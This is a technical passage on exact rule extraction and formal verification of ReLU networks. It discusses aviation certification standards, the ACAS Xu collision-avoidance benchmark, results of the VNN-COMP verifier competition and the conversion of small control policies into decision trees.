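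Thrun's networks had smooth S-shaped units, but the two-input filter from the first section shows the idea. To check the rule "if both inputs are at least 0.65, block", we assume that some pair of inputs breaks it, so the score 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 is zero or less.

1. Working forward, h₁ is between 0.3 and 1, and h₂ is between 0 and 0.35. The score could be as low as −0.25, so there is no contradiction yet.
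2. Working backward from a score of at most zero, 2h₁ can be at most 0.5 + h₂. This means that h₁ is at most 0.425 and h₂ is at least 0.1.
3. At the inputs, x₁ must therefore exceed x₂ by at least 0.1, which makes x₁ at least 0.75. The sum x₁ + x₂ can be at most 1.425, which makes x₁ at most 0.775.
4. Working forward again, h₁ is at least 0.4 and h₂ is at most 0.125. The score is at least 0.175, which contradicts the assumption.

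If the ranges stop changing without a contradiction, the rule may be true or false. Thrun notes that the method analyzes each layer separately, which leaves some ranges wider than necessary and can prevent it from confirming correct rules. It is therefore an incomplete verifier, in the terms used earlier.

Thrun also used the method to build a rule list for a robot arm mounted on a table. The network predicted the position of the arm's tip, and joint angles that would push the tip into the table counted as unsafe. The program started from a random setting of the joints and enlarged the range of each angle as long as it could still prove the rule. One rule established that 17.1% of all settings were safe using only two conditions, a second joint angle of at most 90.5° and a third of at most 27.3°.

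After that, coverage grew more slowly. On average, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the settings, the first 100 covered 47.8%, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. Most of the remaining settings were close to the border between safe and unsafe, where an operator most needs an answer. Because that border is curved, no finite number of boxes can cover everything. A ReLU network has only flat borders, so a finite list of oblique rules can cover its whole domain, although the list may be impractically long. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that anyone could map arbitrary networks accurately into compact rule sets.

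### What conventional software standards assume

Aviation authorities normally expect airborne software to follow DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. The standard is stricter for software whose failure could cause more harm. Developers write requirements, refine them into more detailed ones, and link each piece of code to the requirement it implements. They then test the software against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. If the tests never run a piece of code, it may not correspond to any requirement.

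Neural networks fit this scheme badly. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, concluded in a joint "statement of concerns" that existing standards are inadequate for certifying safety-critical AI, according to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. Their 2025 presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, lists the main gaps. Engineers write conventional software from requirements, and other people can read the code and trace it back to those requirements. A trained network comes from data, and people can't directly understand its design or trace its details to a functional need.

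Coverage also loses most of its meaning. Suppose a tester tries the two-input filter on (0.2, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.6). Both units are off for the first input, which the filter allows, and on for the second, which it blocks. These two tests exercise every branch of the code, but they don't reveal that the filter allows (1, 0.4), although it is required to block whenever x₁ is at least 0.9.

### The new rules for machine learning

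The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with the idea of learning assurance. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA wanted to shift attention to whether the data are correct and representative, and whether what a system learns from samples carries over to unseen conditions in service. In a paper for aviation regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it now expects. Developers should define requirements, verify and validate the system, test its robustness, control data quality, monitor performance in service and link all of this to the aircraft's safety assessment. They should also explain the system's outputs and limitations to a degree that suits the situation.

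Most of the documents behind these expectations are not yet final. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper, which gives guidance on machine learning that assists or cooperates with people. EASA (2026) took comments until August 12 on a proposed Issue 3, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

The concept papers are guidance, and formal rulemaking began in November 2025, when EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA also plans a second proposal, which would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned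 Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave its date as 2026, but EASA had not published it by September.

The industry standard, which SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together as ARP6983 and ED-324, is also late. In August 2025, the two organizations were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of December 31.

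The 2025 draft of the first issue covers only supervised models that stop learning before they go into service, which would exclude the adaptive network in NASA's F-15. It also goes no higher than development assurance level C, the level for functions whose failure would have major effects but not hazardous or catastrophic ones. A network that directly moved an airliner's control surfaces would normally need a higher level.

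In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes the gap similarly. It reports on research from 2021 to 2024 and recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

### A trial of formal methods

EASA has come closest to the subject of exact extraction in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a report it published with the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace in April 2023. Formal methods, which include neural network verifiers, are techniques for proving properties of a system mathematically. The project applied them to a deep-learning model that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft's mechanical bearings. Maintenance crews use the estimates on the ground, so the stakes are lower than in flight control.

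According to EASA, the ForMuLA project showed that formal methods can assess a model's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended, for a set of key objectives in the concept paper. It also found that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. The project does not recommend any particular method or tool, so it is not an approved route to certification. But it gives developers good reason to expect EASA to consider mathematical proofs about a network as evidence.

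Rule extraction does not appear in EASA's public summaries of ForMuLA and NPA 2025-07, or in the 2025 presentation of ARP6983. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives, but that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet them. A developer could therefore still propose extracted rules, but would have to persuade the authority that they would help meet those objectives.

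### Which demands extracted rules could meet

Extracted rules are strongest as evidence that a component meets its requirements. If they are exact and cover the whole stated domain, a reviewer can check every region against the specification. This fills the gap that code coverage leaves, provided the reviewer uses the formulas instead of testing only one input per region. One test per region is not enough because the filter's decision can change within a region. For example, (0.9, 0.6) and (1, 0.4) lie in the same region, but the filter blocks one and allows the other.

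Exact rules are almost as well suited to showing robustness. The coefficients in each formula show exactly how fast the output changes with each input. For the two-input filter, the absolute values of the coefficients in any one formula add up to at most 4, so an error of up to 0.01 in each input changes the score by at most 0.04. The score is continuous, so this limit also holds when an error moves the input across a border between formulas. A prompt with a score above 0.04 stays blocked as long as each input is off by no more than 0.01.

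Traceability is harder to establish. A reviewer can link the rule "block if x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂ > 2.5" to a requirement and prove that the two are compatible, but no requirement explains why x₂ has three times the weight of x₁. That weight came from training. Extracting the rule reveals it but doesn't provide the reason for it, as conventional traceability would.

Rules could help with explanation if there are few of them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers black-box systems unsuitable when nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. An exact rule makes each decision trackable, but pilots or reviewers may not understand it, because rules become long when there are many inputs and units.

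Rule extraction does little to meet the data requirements. The rules describe what the network learned, and they would be just as exact if the training data were mislabeled or came from the wrong aircraft. Developers could still compare a complete list of the rules' regions with the training set to find regions with no examples. EASA wants data that represent the conditions of use, so an empty region inside those conditions would be a reason to collect more. A region with examples could still have too few or bad ones.

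The rules can't show whether the specification is right either. The filter meets the requirement to block when both inputs are at least 0.9. If there is danger whenever x₁ is at least 0.9, regardless of x₂, the filter is unsafe even though the proof is correct. Only people who understand the hazard can find this mistake, though readable rules may help them notice it.

Finally, a certifier has to trust the program that extracts the rules. Under DO-178C, developers must qualify a tool (show that it is reliable enough for its job) if it replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output. EASA proposes a similar principle for AI-based tools. The extractor's important errors would be missing regions and wrong formulas. A separate program that confirms each formula and checks that the regions fill the domain could reduce the need to qualify the extractor. Developers would also have to show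 that the software on the aircraft computes the same function as the network they analyzed, even after rounding.

Extraction therefore has a plausible role for small, frozen networks with a clear specification, although a verifier could supply much of the same evidence about requirements and robustness. The next section covers aircraft collision avoidance, which has been the standard test of what these methods can handle.

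### Guardrail classifiers

It is unclear whether any authority certifies guardrail classifiers, the models that decide whether to block a prompt or response, in a comparable way. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, and a draft from ISO/IEC (2025) covers the verification and validation of AI systems more broadly, but neither is specific to guardrails. Banks have somewhat closer oversight through supervisors' rules on model risk (see the section on credit classifiers).

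A guardrail developer can follow these standards, but an aircraft developer must satisfy an aviation authority before the aircraft may fly. The guardrail developer may also lack an equivalent of the aircraft's safety assessment from which to derive a specification. For a flight component, engineers can often state the allowed range of a speed or an angle. For a guardrail, the developer must translate a requirement to block dangerous prompts into a statement about the classifier's numerical inputs before anyone can check it against extracted rules.

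## Aircraft collision avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises whether to turn, and how sharply, when another aircraft comes close. Such systems traditionally looked up their advice in a very large table. Engineers trained 45 small ReLU networks to approximate the table, which saves memory and lookup time. Researchers have used these networks as a benchmark since 2017, so results exist both for methods that enumerate a network's regions and for verifiers.

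### The networks and their specifications

Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 units each, or 300 units in total, and about 13,000 weights and biases. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each of the 45 networks handles a different combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

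In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published ten specifications for these networks together with Reluplex, an early verifier. Two of them are, in words:

- **Specification 2:** if the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score. In other words, the network must not rank it as the worst advisory.
- **Specification 3:** if the intruder is directly ahead and flying toward the aircraft, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The network must advise a turn.

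Numerical limits define phrases such as "far away", so each specification applies to a box in the five-dimensional input space.

These specifications are easy to check within a single linear region. An input violates specification 3 if it lies in the box and "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the other four advisories. All five scores are linear within the region, so these conditions are linear inequalities, and one linear program can determine whether any input in the region meets them all. For specification 2, the four inequalities between scores are reversed. Checking all the regions that overlap the box is the hard part.

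The specifications also require little. A network that always advised "strong left" would satisfy specification 3, even when turning left was wrong.

### Moving from region to region

Xu and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, developed a method that visits every region in a box without first listing all the conceivable patterns. For a network with one hidden layer, it works as follows:

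1. Pick any input in the box, run the network on it and record the activation pattern.
2. Reverse one unit's inequality, keep the others, and use a linear program to check whether any input in the box satisfies the new list. If one does, the boundary is real and there is a neighboring region on the other side. Do this for each unit in turn.
3. Put each new neighbor in a queue, skipping any pattern already checked.
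4. Take the next region from the queue and repeat. Stop when the queue is empty.

In the two-input filter from the first section, the program might start at (0.2, 0.4), where both units are off. Reversing the inequality for h₁ leads to a nonempty region containing (0.5, 0.8), and reversing the one for h₂ leads to another containing (0.4, 0.2). From the first of these, the program reaches the region where both units are on. Every other reversal gives a pattern it has already checked, so it stops after solving three linear programs, having found all four regions.

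Xu and colleagues prove that this procedure can't miss a region. Take two regions whose patterns differ in K units, and suppose none of those K boundaries could be crossed from the first region. Then the inequalities for those K boundaries would all be redundant, and removing them would leave the first region unchanged. But the remaining inequalities also hold throughout the second region, so the first region would contain the second, which is impossible. At least one of the K boundaries can therefore be crossed, and crossing it leads to a region whose pattern differs from the second region's in only K − 1 units. Repeating this step eventually reaches the second region.

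The method saves most of its work by first checking whether each unit's boundary passes through the box. If a boundary doesn't, the method never tries to cross it. For the filter with both inputs at least 0.9, h₁ is always on, so only the boundary of h₂ matters and there are two regions to visit. In general, the worst case falls from 2ⁿ regions to 2ᵏ, where n is the number of units and k is the number of boundaries that cross the box. Memory use can grow just as fast, because the program has to store every pattern it has checked.

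In deeper networks, when a unit in the first layer switches, the formulas for all units in later layers change, so reversing a single inequality no longer describes the neighboring region. The program therefore works layer by layer. It moves between the regions created by the first layer and, inside each of these, between the smaller regions created by the second layer, and so on.

### What the traversal found

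Xu and colleagues tested specifications 2, 3 and 4 on all 45 networks. Specification 4 is like specification 3, except that the intruder is flying away more slowly than the aircraft is approaching. They wrote the program in Python and used a general-purpose solver for the linear programs.

For each network that violates specification 3 or 4, the program found a violation in the first region it visited. Specification 2 required visiting many more regions, but 10,000 were enough to identify most of the networks that violate it. To confirm that a network satisfies its specification, the program has to visit every region in the box.

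The number of regions can also vary widely between boxes of the same size. In a second test, the same researchers checked whether small pixel changes could alter the predictions of a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 20 units. They scaled pixel values from 0 to 1. With changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, they found an altered prediction for 11 of 50 images. With changes of up to 0.05, the program often found one in the same region as the original image, but for some images it visited more than 10,000 regions before finding one.

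Because the traversal has each region's formula, it can also find the highest and lowest output in a box, or check whether the output always rises with a particular input and show where it doesn't. It can also find the smallest change to an input that changes the decision. Each time it finds a closer input that changes the decision, it shrinks the area it still has to search.

According to Xu and colleagues, the closest earlier method is Joseph Vincent and Mac Schwager's "reachable polyhedral marching" (2021), designed for robots with neural network components. It also uses linear programs to find a region's real boundaries and then crosses them. Xu and colleagues say that working layer by layer reduces the overhead and finds neighboring regions faster, but their case studies do not compare the two methods directly.

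### Exact answers along a line

An auditor can avoid most of the growth in the number of regions by analyzing the network along a line through the input space instead of over a box. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced a method called ExactLine, which divides the line between two chosen inputs into segments on which the network is linear. It follows the line through the first layer and marks every point where a unit switches, then repeats this within each segment for each later layer.

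Suppose that x₂ stays at 0.6 in the two-input filter while x₁ goes from 0 to 1. The unit h₁ switches on at x₁ = 0.4 and h₂ at x₁ = 0.6, which divides the line into three segments. The scores at x₁ = 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 are −0.5, −0.5, −0.1 and 0.3. The score is linear within each segment, so these four numbers determine it everywhere on the line. It rises from −0.1 to 0.3 over the last segment and reaches zero a quarter of the way along, at 0.7, so the filter blocks exactly when x₁ is above 0.7. A tester who tried only 0, 0.5 and 1 would know that the filter starts blocking somewhere between 0.5 and 1.

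For a network with l layers of d units, the number of segments is at most of order dˡ. For six layers of 50 units, this bound allows billions of segments, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found that most units don't switch along a given line. The method took seconds in all their uses, including those on ACAS Xu.

In one head-on scenario with varying distance to the intruder, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" in the middle of a range where the network otherwise advised "weak left". A plot made from sampled points missed this stretch. Applying ExactLine to many lines through the horizontal plane around the aircraft revealed other patches of strong turns surrounded by weak ones. It also revealed a large area behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left could cause the network to advise a weak left turn, toward the intruder.

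Sotoudeh and Thakur call this behavior potentially dangerous, but the plot alone doesn't show how dangerous it is. A weak turn toward a slow aircraft far behind might be harmless. The lookup table might also give the same advice, in which case the network would have copied it correctly. An auditor would have to compare the network with the table or simulate the encounter to find out.

A denser sample might have found the same patches, but nobody knows in advance how dense a sample has to be. ExactLine removes this problem along each line but not between lines. The plots also vary only the intruder's distance and direction, so they don't show what happens at other speeds and headings.

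### Splitting cases only when necessary

Verifiers start from the specification and look for an input that breaks it. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programs, to do this. It treats each unit's weighted sum and its output as two separate variables and at first ignores the ReLU rule that connects them. It finds values that satisfy all the linear conditions, then looks for a unit whose values break the ReLU rule and repairs them. The repair may break another condition, which Reluplex then has to fix.

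Suppose Reluplex has to check whether the filter always blocks when x₁ is at least 0.9. It looks for an input in that range with a score of zero or less. It might begin with x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.9 and both outputs set to 0, which gives a score of −0.5. But the weighted sum of h₁ is 0.8, so its output can't be 0. Raising the output to 0.8 increases the score to 1.1, which is too high, so the program has to change the inputs. If it lowers x₂ to 0, the output of h₁ becomes 0 and that of h₂ becomes 0.9. All the values now match and the score is −1.4, so (0.9, 0) is a counterexample.

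If the program has to repair the same unit too often, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. When every case leads to a contradiction, the specification holds. In the worst case, a network with 300 units could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, but the program splits only on the units it repairs too often. Even so, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that the original run times on ACAS Xu ranged from seconds to days and that some of the checks never finished.

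NeuralSAT, a newer verifier, also splits cases. When a combination of on and off units leads to a contradiction, it records the reason and skips other cases that would fail in the same way.

### Pushing a whole set through the network

The verifiers nnenum and NNV track sets of inputs through the network as star sets. A star set consists of a center point, directions in which to move away from it, and linear limits on how far to move. A linear layer turns one star set into another by transforming the center and the directions. At a ReLU, an exact analysis splits the set in two if the unit's boundary cuts through it, and otherwise keeps it in one piece.

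For the filter with x₁ at least 0.9, the starting set is a narrow rectangle. The boundary of h₁ cuts it in two, and the boundary of h₂ then cuts one of the pieces again. This leaves three pieces, one for each activation pattern that occurs in the rectangle. Exact analysis with star sets therefore lists the regions inside the specified box, as the traversal does. NNV can also use this analysis to construct the complete set of inputs that violate a specification. For the filter, that set would be the four-sided area from the first section, which makes up just under 52% of the rectangle.

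NNV and nnenum both try to avoid the work of exact analysis. NNV first tests a fixed number of inputs for violations. If it finds none, it encloses the possible outputs in a larger, simpler set. If that set contains no forbidden output, the specification holds. Otherwise, NNV tries a tighter enclosure, and it uses exact analysis only as a last resort. nnenum combines several levels of approximation with star sets and remains complete.

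### Bounding many regions at once

The tool α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation calculates limits on the output that hold for every input in the box. If these limits are too loose to prove the specification, branch and bound divides the problem into smaller parts and calculates tighter limits for each.

The rule "if both inputs are at least 0.65, block" shows how this works on the two-input filter. In the rule's box, h₁ is always on, but x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.35 to 0.35, so h₂ can be on or off. Thrun's method, which proved the same rule in the previous section, began with a lower bound of −0.25 on the score.

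This bound combines the worst value of h₁ with the worst value of h₂, although no single input produces both. Bound propagation does better by keeping track of how each unit depends on the inputs. It replaces the bent function h₂ with a straight line that is never below it:

h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.175.

The line meets the true function at both ends of the range, where h₂ is 0 and 0.35. Since h₂ lowers the score, an upper limit on h₂ gives a lower limit on the score:

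score ≥ 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.175 − 0.5 = 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 2.675.

This is lowest when both inputs are 0.65, where it equals −0.075. The bound is much closer but still negative, so the program splits on h₂. If h₂ is off, the score is 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.5. If it is on, the score is x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.5. Both scores are at least 0.1 in the box, so the answer is UNSAT and the rule holds.

In this case the program ended up examining both regions in the box. A slightly weaker requirement avoids that. If the filter must block whenever both inputs are at least 0.7, the same calculation gives

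score ≥ 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 2.65 ≥ 0.15.

One bound now covers both regions and there is no need to split.

The α in the tool's name refers to adjusting the straight lines to make the bounds as tight as possible, and the β refers to including the conditions from earlier splits in the calculation. The tool can also split the input box. Units have narrower ranges in a smaller box, so fewer of them are undecided. This suits networks with few inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu. Halving every side of the box gives 32 smaller boxes with five inputs, but over a billion with 30.

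If the bounds keep failing, the program still has to split on one unit after another until it has gone through the regions individually.

### The verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The organizers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. In 2025, a tool earned 10 points for each correct answer, whether it proved the specification or found a violation, and lost 150 for each incorrect one. It earned no points if it ran out of time, and no bonus for speed. The organizers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

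The large penalty matters because the organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a violation and another reports a proof, the first has to supply an input, and the organizers run the network on it to see which tool is right.

The ACAS Xu benchmark checks specifications 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and specifications 5 to 10 on one network each, which makes 186 instances. The time limit was 116 seconds per instance. The 2025 results were as follows:

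| Tool | Main approach | Proved | Violations found | Solved, out of 186 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation with branch and bound | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | Case splitting that learns from contradictions | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| nnenum | Star sets, with approximations | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| PyRAT | Approximate sets with branch and bound | 139 | 46 | 185 |
| CORA | Approximate sets with splitting | 137 | 46 | 183 |
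| SobolBox | Sampling and optimization | 118 | 43 | 161 |
| NNV | Approximations, then exact star sets | 71 | 39 | 110 |

Three tools with different methods solved every instance and found the same numbers of proofs and violations. On the first dozen instances in the published list, nnenum typically took between one and two seconds, α,β-CROWN about eight and NeuralSAT about 18. Startup time may explain part of this difference. The organizers measured it at about six seconds for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and under one second for nnenum.

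Both nnenum and NNV use star sets, so the gap between them suggests that success depends heavily on how well a tool avoids splitting, although the two programs also differ in many other ways.

SobolBox samples the network, searches for extreme outputs and reports UNSAT if none of those it finds breaks the specification. It is not a verifier in the strict sense, and its developers describe these UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, it received one penalty for an incorrect or unsupported answer.

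### How far to trust an UNSAT answer

An UNSAT answer usually depends on the verifier's code being correct, whereas a SAT answer comes with an input to check. The 2025 competition tested this with 50 instances that all had hidden violations. α,β-CROWN found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 but wrongly reported UNSAT for another 12, and CORA did so for 18. For ACAS Xu, several independently written tools agree, which is good evidence that the 139 proofs are right. A developer with a new component would have no such record and would have to run several tools.

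The organizers hope eventually to require a proof that a separate program could check for every UNSAT answer. A complete list of regions could serve as this proof, but a proof based on bounds could be much shorter because one bound can replace thousands of regions.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the 2026 competition kept the same 186 instances and time limit. The organizers tightened the check on violations, so an input just outside the specified box no longer counts. α,β-CROWN again came first overall on the main benchmarks. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect or unsupported answers on those benchmarks and nnenum had 58, although both had solved all of ACAS Xu the year before.

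Vibecheck, a new tool, came second, with no incorrect answers listed. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Building tools this way could make it easier to check an UNSAT answer with a second tool, but someone would still have to show that the new tool is reliable.

Ladner and colleagues also report results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool. It searches for a violation and then tries to prove the specification with bounds, but it never splits a problem into cases. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main part of the competition, so many specifications can be checked without examining regions individually.

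### When the same function has more regions

ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark for the best tools, so researchers have made harder versions of it. One method, ReLUSplitter, rewrites a network to have more undecided units while computing the same function. The 2025 competition used it on instances from ACAS Xu and three image benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 instances and PyRAT 77. The star-set tool nnenum, which had solved every original ACAS Xu instance, solved only 24. The results combine all four benchmarks, so they don't show how much harder the ACAS Xu instances became.

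This kind of rewriting is also a problem for extraction, because a program that moves from pattern to pattern has to visit every new piece before it can merge the pieces that share a formula. The amount of computation both approaches need depends on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes.

The 2026 competition added two more benchmarks derived from ACAS Xu, with 50 instances each. Their names, "isomorphic" and "monotonic", suggest that they compare networks with each other and check whether outputs rise or fall steadily. α,β-CROWN scored highest on both. Such questions used to be hard to express in the competition's format, but a new version allows specifications that involve several networks.

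### A single answer or a map

For the standard specifications, verifiers are the better choice. Xu and colleagues settled three specifications on each of the 45 networks, or 135 cases, while the best verifiers settled all 186 instances within the competition's time limit. There is no direct comparison of speed on the same computer, and the traversal, which is written in Python, could be made faster. But if each region requires 50 linear programs that take a millisecond each, visiting 10,000 regions would take more than eight minutes, and the competition allowed less than two. Verifiers have the greatest advantage on the 139 instances where the specification holds, because a traversal must visit every region in those cases.

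A completed traversal gives the auditor the formula for every region in the box and shows exactly where violations occur, while a verifier normally returns one violating input or none. The difference is smaller than it looks, because NNV can construct the whole set of violations and an auditor can learn more from any verifier by running more queries. To measure a safety margin, for instance, the auditor can check whether the score always stays above 0.05, then above 0.1, and so on.

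The map also covers only the box the auditor chose. An estimate from Hanin and Rolnick's work suggests that a network with 300 units, five inputs and random weights has on the order of 20 billion regions over its full input range. At a thousand regions per second, listing them would take almost eight months for each of the 45 networks. The list would be too long for anyone to read, and a program that searched it for violations would do a verifier's job more slowly.

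Exact maps are most useful for finding problems that nobody thought to specify. None of the specifications described above would have revealed the left turns toward an intruder behind the aircraft, because they only restrict how the network ranks "clear of conflict". Sotoudeh and Thakur found those turns by looking at exact plots. An auditor who decided that the turns were dangerous could write a specification against them, with ranges for all five inputs, and give it to a verifier, which would also check the speeds and headings that the plots left out.

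## Small control policies converted to decision trees

The specifications for ACAS Xu concern one decision at a time. But each decision a controller makes changes the situation it faces next, so an auditor has to check whole sequences of decisions. Chang and colleagues tested whether an exact decision tree makes this easier. They trained small controllers for two standard tasks in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), converted them into equivalent trees, and ran the same checks on the networks and the trees.

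### The two tasks

In MountainCar, a car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed. The controller receives the car's position and velocity, and at each time step it pushes left, pushes right or does nothing. In CartPole, the controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. It receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

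Both controllers are ReLU networks with one output score per action, and the action with the highest score wins.

A specification for a control loop consists of a set of starting states, a set of goal states and a number of time steps, T. For MountainCar, the car starts at rest at a position between −0.11 and −0.10 and must reach position 0.5 within T steps. For CartPole, the cart's position and the pole's angle both start between −0.1 and 0, with no motion, and the pole must be within 12 degrees of upright after T steps. (The paper's formula for this goal has the inequality the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.)

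Both specifications are weak. The MountainCar interval is only 0.01 wide and lies outside the standard task's starting range of −0.6 to −0.4. The CartPole condition applies only to the last step, so a run in which the pole tilts too far but recovers by then would pass.

### Three rules for building the tree

The conversion starts at the root, which every input reaches, and works downward. At each node, the program knows which inputs can arrive there, because the tests on the way down define a convex region. It then applies the first of these rules that fits:

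1. If some hidden unit is on for part of the region and off for the rest, split the region on that unit. Take units in earlier layers first.
2. If every unit is settled but two or more actions can still win somewhere in the region, split on the difference between two of their scores.
3. Otherwise, one action wins everywhere in the region, so make the node a leaf with that action.

Chang and colleagues illustrate the rules with a network that has two inputs and a single hidden unit. If the network were a MountainCar controller, the unit would compute h = ReLU(velocity), and the scores would be 0.001 for left, 0 for idle and h for right. The unit can be on or off, so the root tests whether the velocity is above zero. If it isn't, the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0, and the node becomes a leaf for left. If it is, either left or right can win, so the tree next tests whether the velocity exceeds 0.001.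 The tree has three leaves, two for left and one for right. The policy is sensible for this task because it pushes the car in the direction it is already moving.

The conversion uses linear programs to check whether a split is necessary. Suppose the network had a second unit that switches on when the velocity exceeds 0.02. A linear program would find no input that turns this unit on in the branch where the velocity is at most zero, so the conversion would treat the unit as off there and create no branch for it. A tree that split on every unit everywhere would contain many empty branches, and Chang and colleagues estimate that the share they avoid grows with the number of layers.

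The tree and the network provably choose the same action for every possible input, provided both break ties in the same way. The construction uses no training data, unlike methods that build only the branches their examples reach (see the section on credit classifiers). The tree also covers positions and velocities that the car can never have, so an auditor who restricted it to possible states could only make it smaller.

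The paper calls the result a soft decision tree because each test applies an S-shaped function to a weighted sum and compares the output with 0.5. The output exceeds 0.5 exactly when the weighted sum is positive, so the tree behaves like an ordinary oblique decision tree.

The rules remove branches that no input reaches, but they don't merge branches that lead to the same action. For the two-input filter from the first section, they would give six leaves, while pruning by hand gave five. The extra leaf appears because the first rule splits on h₂ even when h₁ is off, although the filter always allows the prompt in that case.

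### What the size theorem promises

Chang and colleagues write that the size of the tree "scales polynomially" with the width of the hidden layers, unlike earlier exact conversions whose worst case is exponential in the width. The claim is correct, but only for a fixed number of inputs and layers.

Their proof uses the same kind of bound as the section on the number of rules. It multiplies the largest number of regions, R(n, d), that each layer of n units could create on its own in a space of d inputs. With K actions, the number of nodes in the tree is at most

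R(n₁, d) · R(n₂, d) · … · 2ᴷ,

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the widths of the hidden layers.

For wide layers, R(n, d) grows roughly as nᵈ, so doubling the width of every layer multiplies the bound by about 2ᵈᴸ, where d is the number of inputs and L is the number of hidden layers. That factor is 4 for two inputs and one hidden layer, 16 for two inputs and two layers, and 256 for four inputs and two layers. The bound grows exponentially with both the number of inputs and the depth.

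| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Upper bound on nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar controller | 2 | 64 | 16,648 |
| MountainCar controller | 2 | 64, 64 | About 35 million |
| CartPole controller | 4 | 8 | 652 |
| CartPole controller | 4 | 8, 8 | 106,276 |
| Hypothetical larger CartPole controller | 4 | 64, 64 | About 1.8 trillion |
| One ACAS Xu network | 5 | Six layers of 50 | About 6 × 10³⁹ |

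Chang and colleagues trained the four controllers in the first rows. They converted every controller in their experiments in under 60 seconds, so the larger MountainCar tree must have been far below its limit. This fits Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for networks with random weights, which gives about 8,000 regions for 128 units and two inputs. With four inputs, the estimate is about 11 million. In the experiments, the CartPole trees also grew faster than the MountainCar trees, which Chang and colleagues attribute to CartPole having more inputs.

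A developer can also plan for the tree before training. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* does this by training two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Only the actor is needed after training, so only it has to be converted to a tree, and it can be kept small even if the critic is large. The resulting policies did at least as well as those from algorithms designed to search for readable programs, and often much better. The conversion is cruder than the one by Chang and colleagues because it creates a test for every unit on every branch, even on branches that no input reaches.

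### Two ways to check a control loop

Chang and colleagues verify the loop in two ways. In one-shot verification, they write all T steps as a single logical formula. The formula is true when the system starts in an allowed state, follows the controller and the laws of motion at every step, and fails to reach the goal. If no values satisfy the formula (UNSAT), the specification holds. The drawback is that the formula contains T copies of the controller.

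Recursive reachability analysis takes one or two steps at a time. It computes where the system could be after those steps, encloses the result in a box, and uses that box as the next starting set. This keeps each formula short, but the boxes include states that the system can't reach. For example, suppose a coasting car's position and velocity both lie between 0 and 1. If each step adds the velocity to the position, the new position is between 0 and 2. The box now includes a car at position 2 with zero velocity, but a car with zero velocity would still be at 1 or below.

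Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, warn that such errors compound and quickly make the analysis too pessimistic over long periods. Controllers that choose between separate actions make this worse. The one-unit controller pushes left at a velocity of 0.0009 and right at 0.0011. If the rectangle extends slightly past the border between the two actions, the analysis has to follow a push that never happens.

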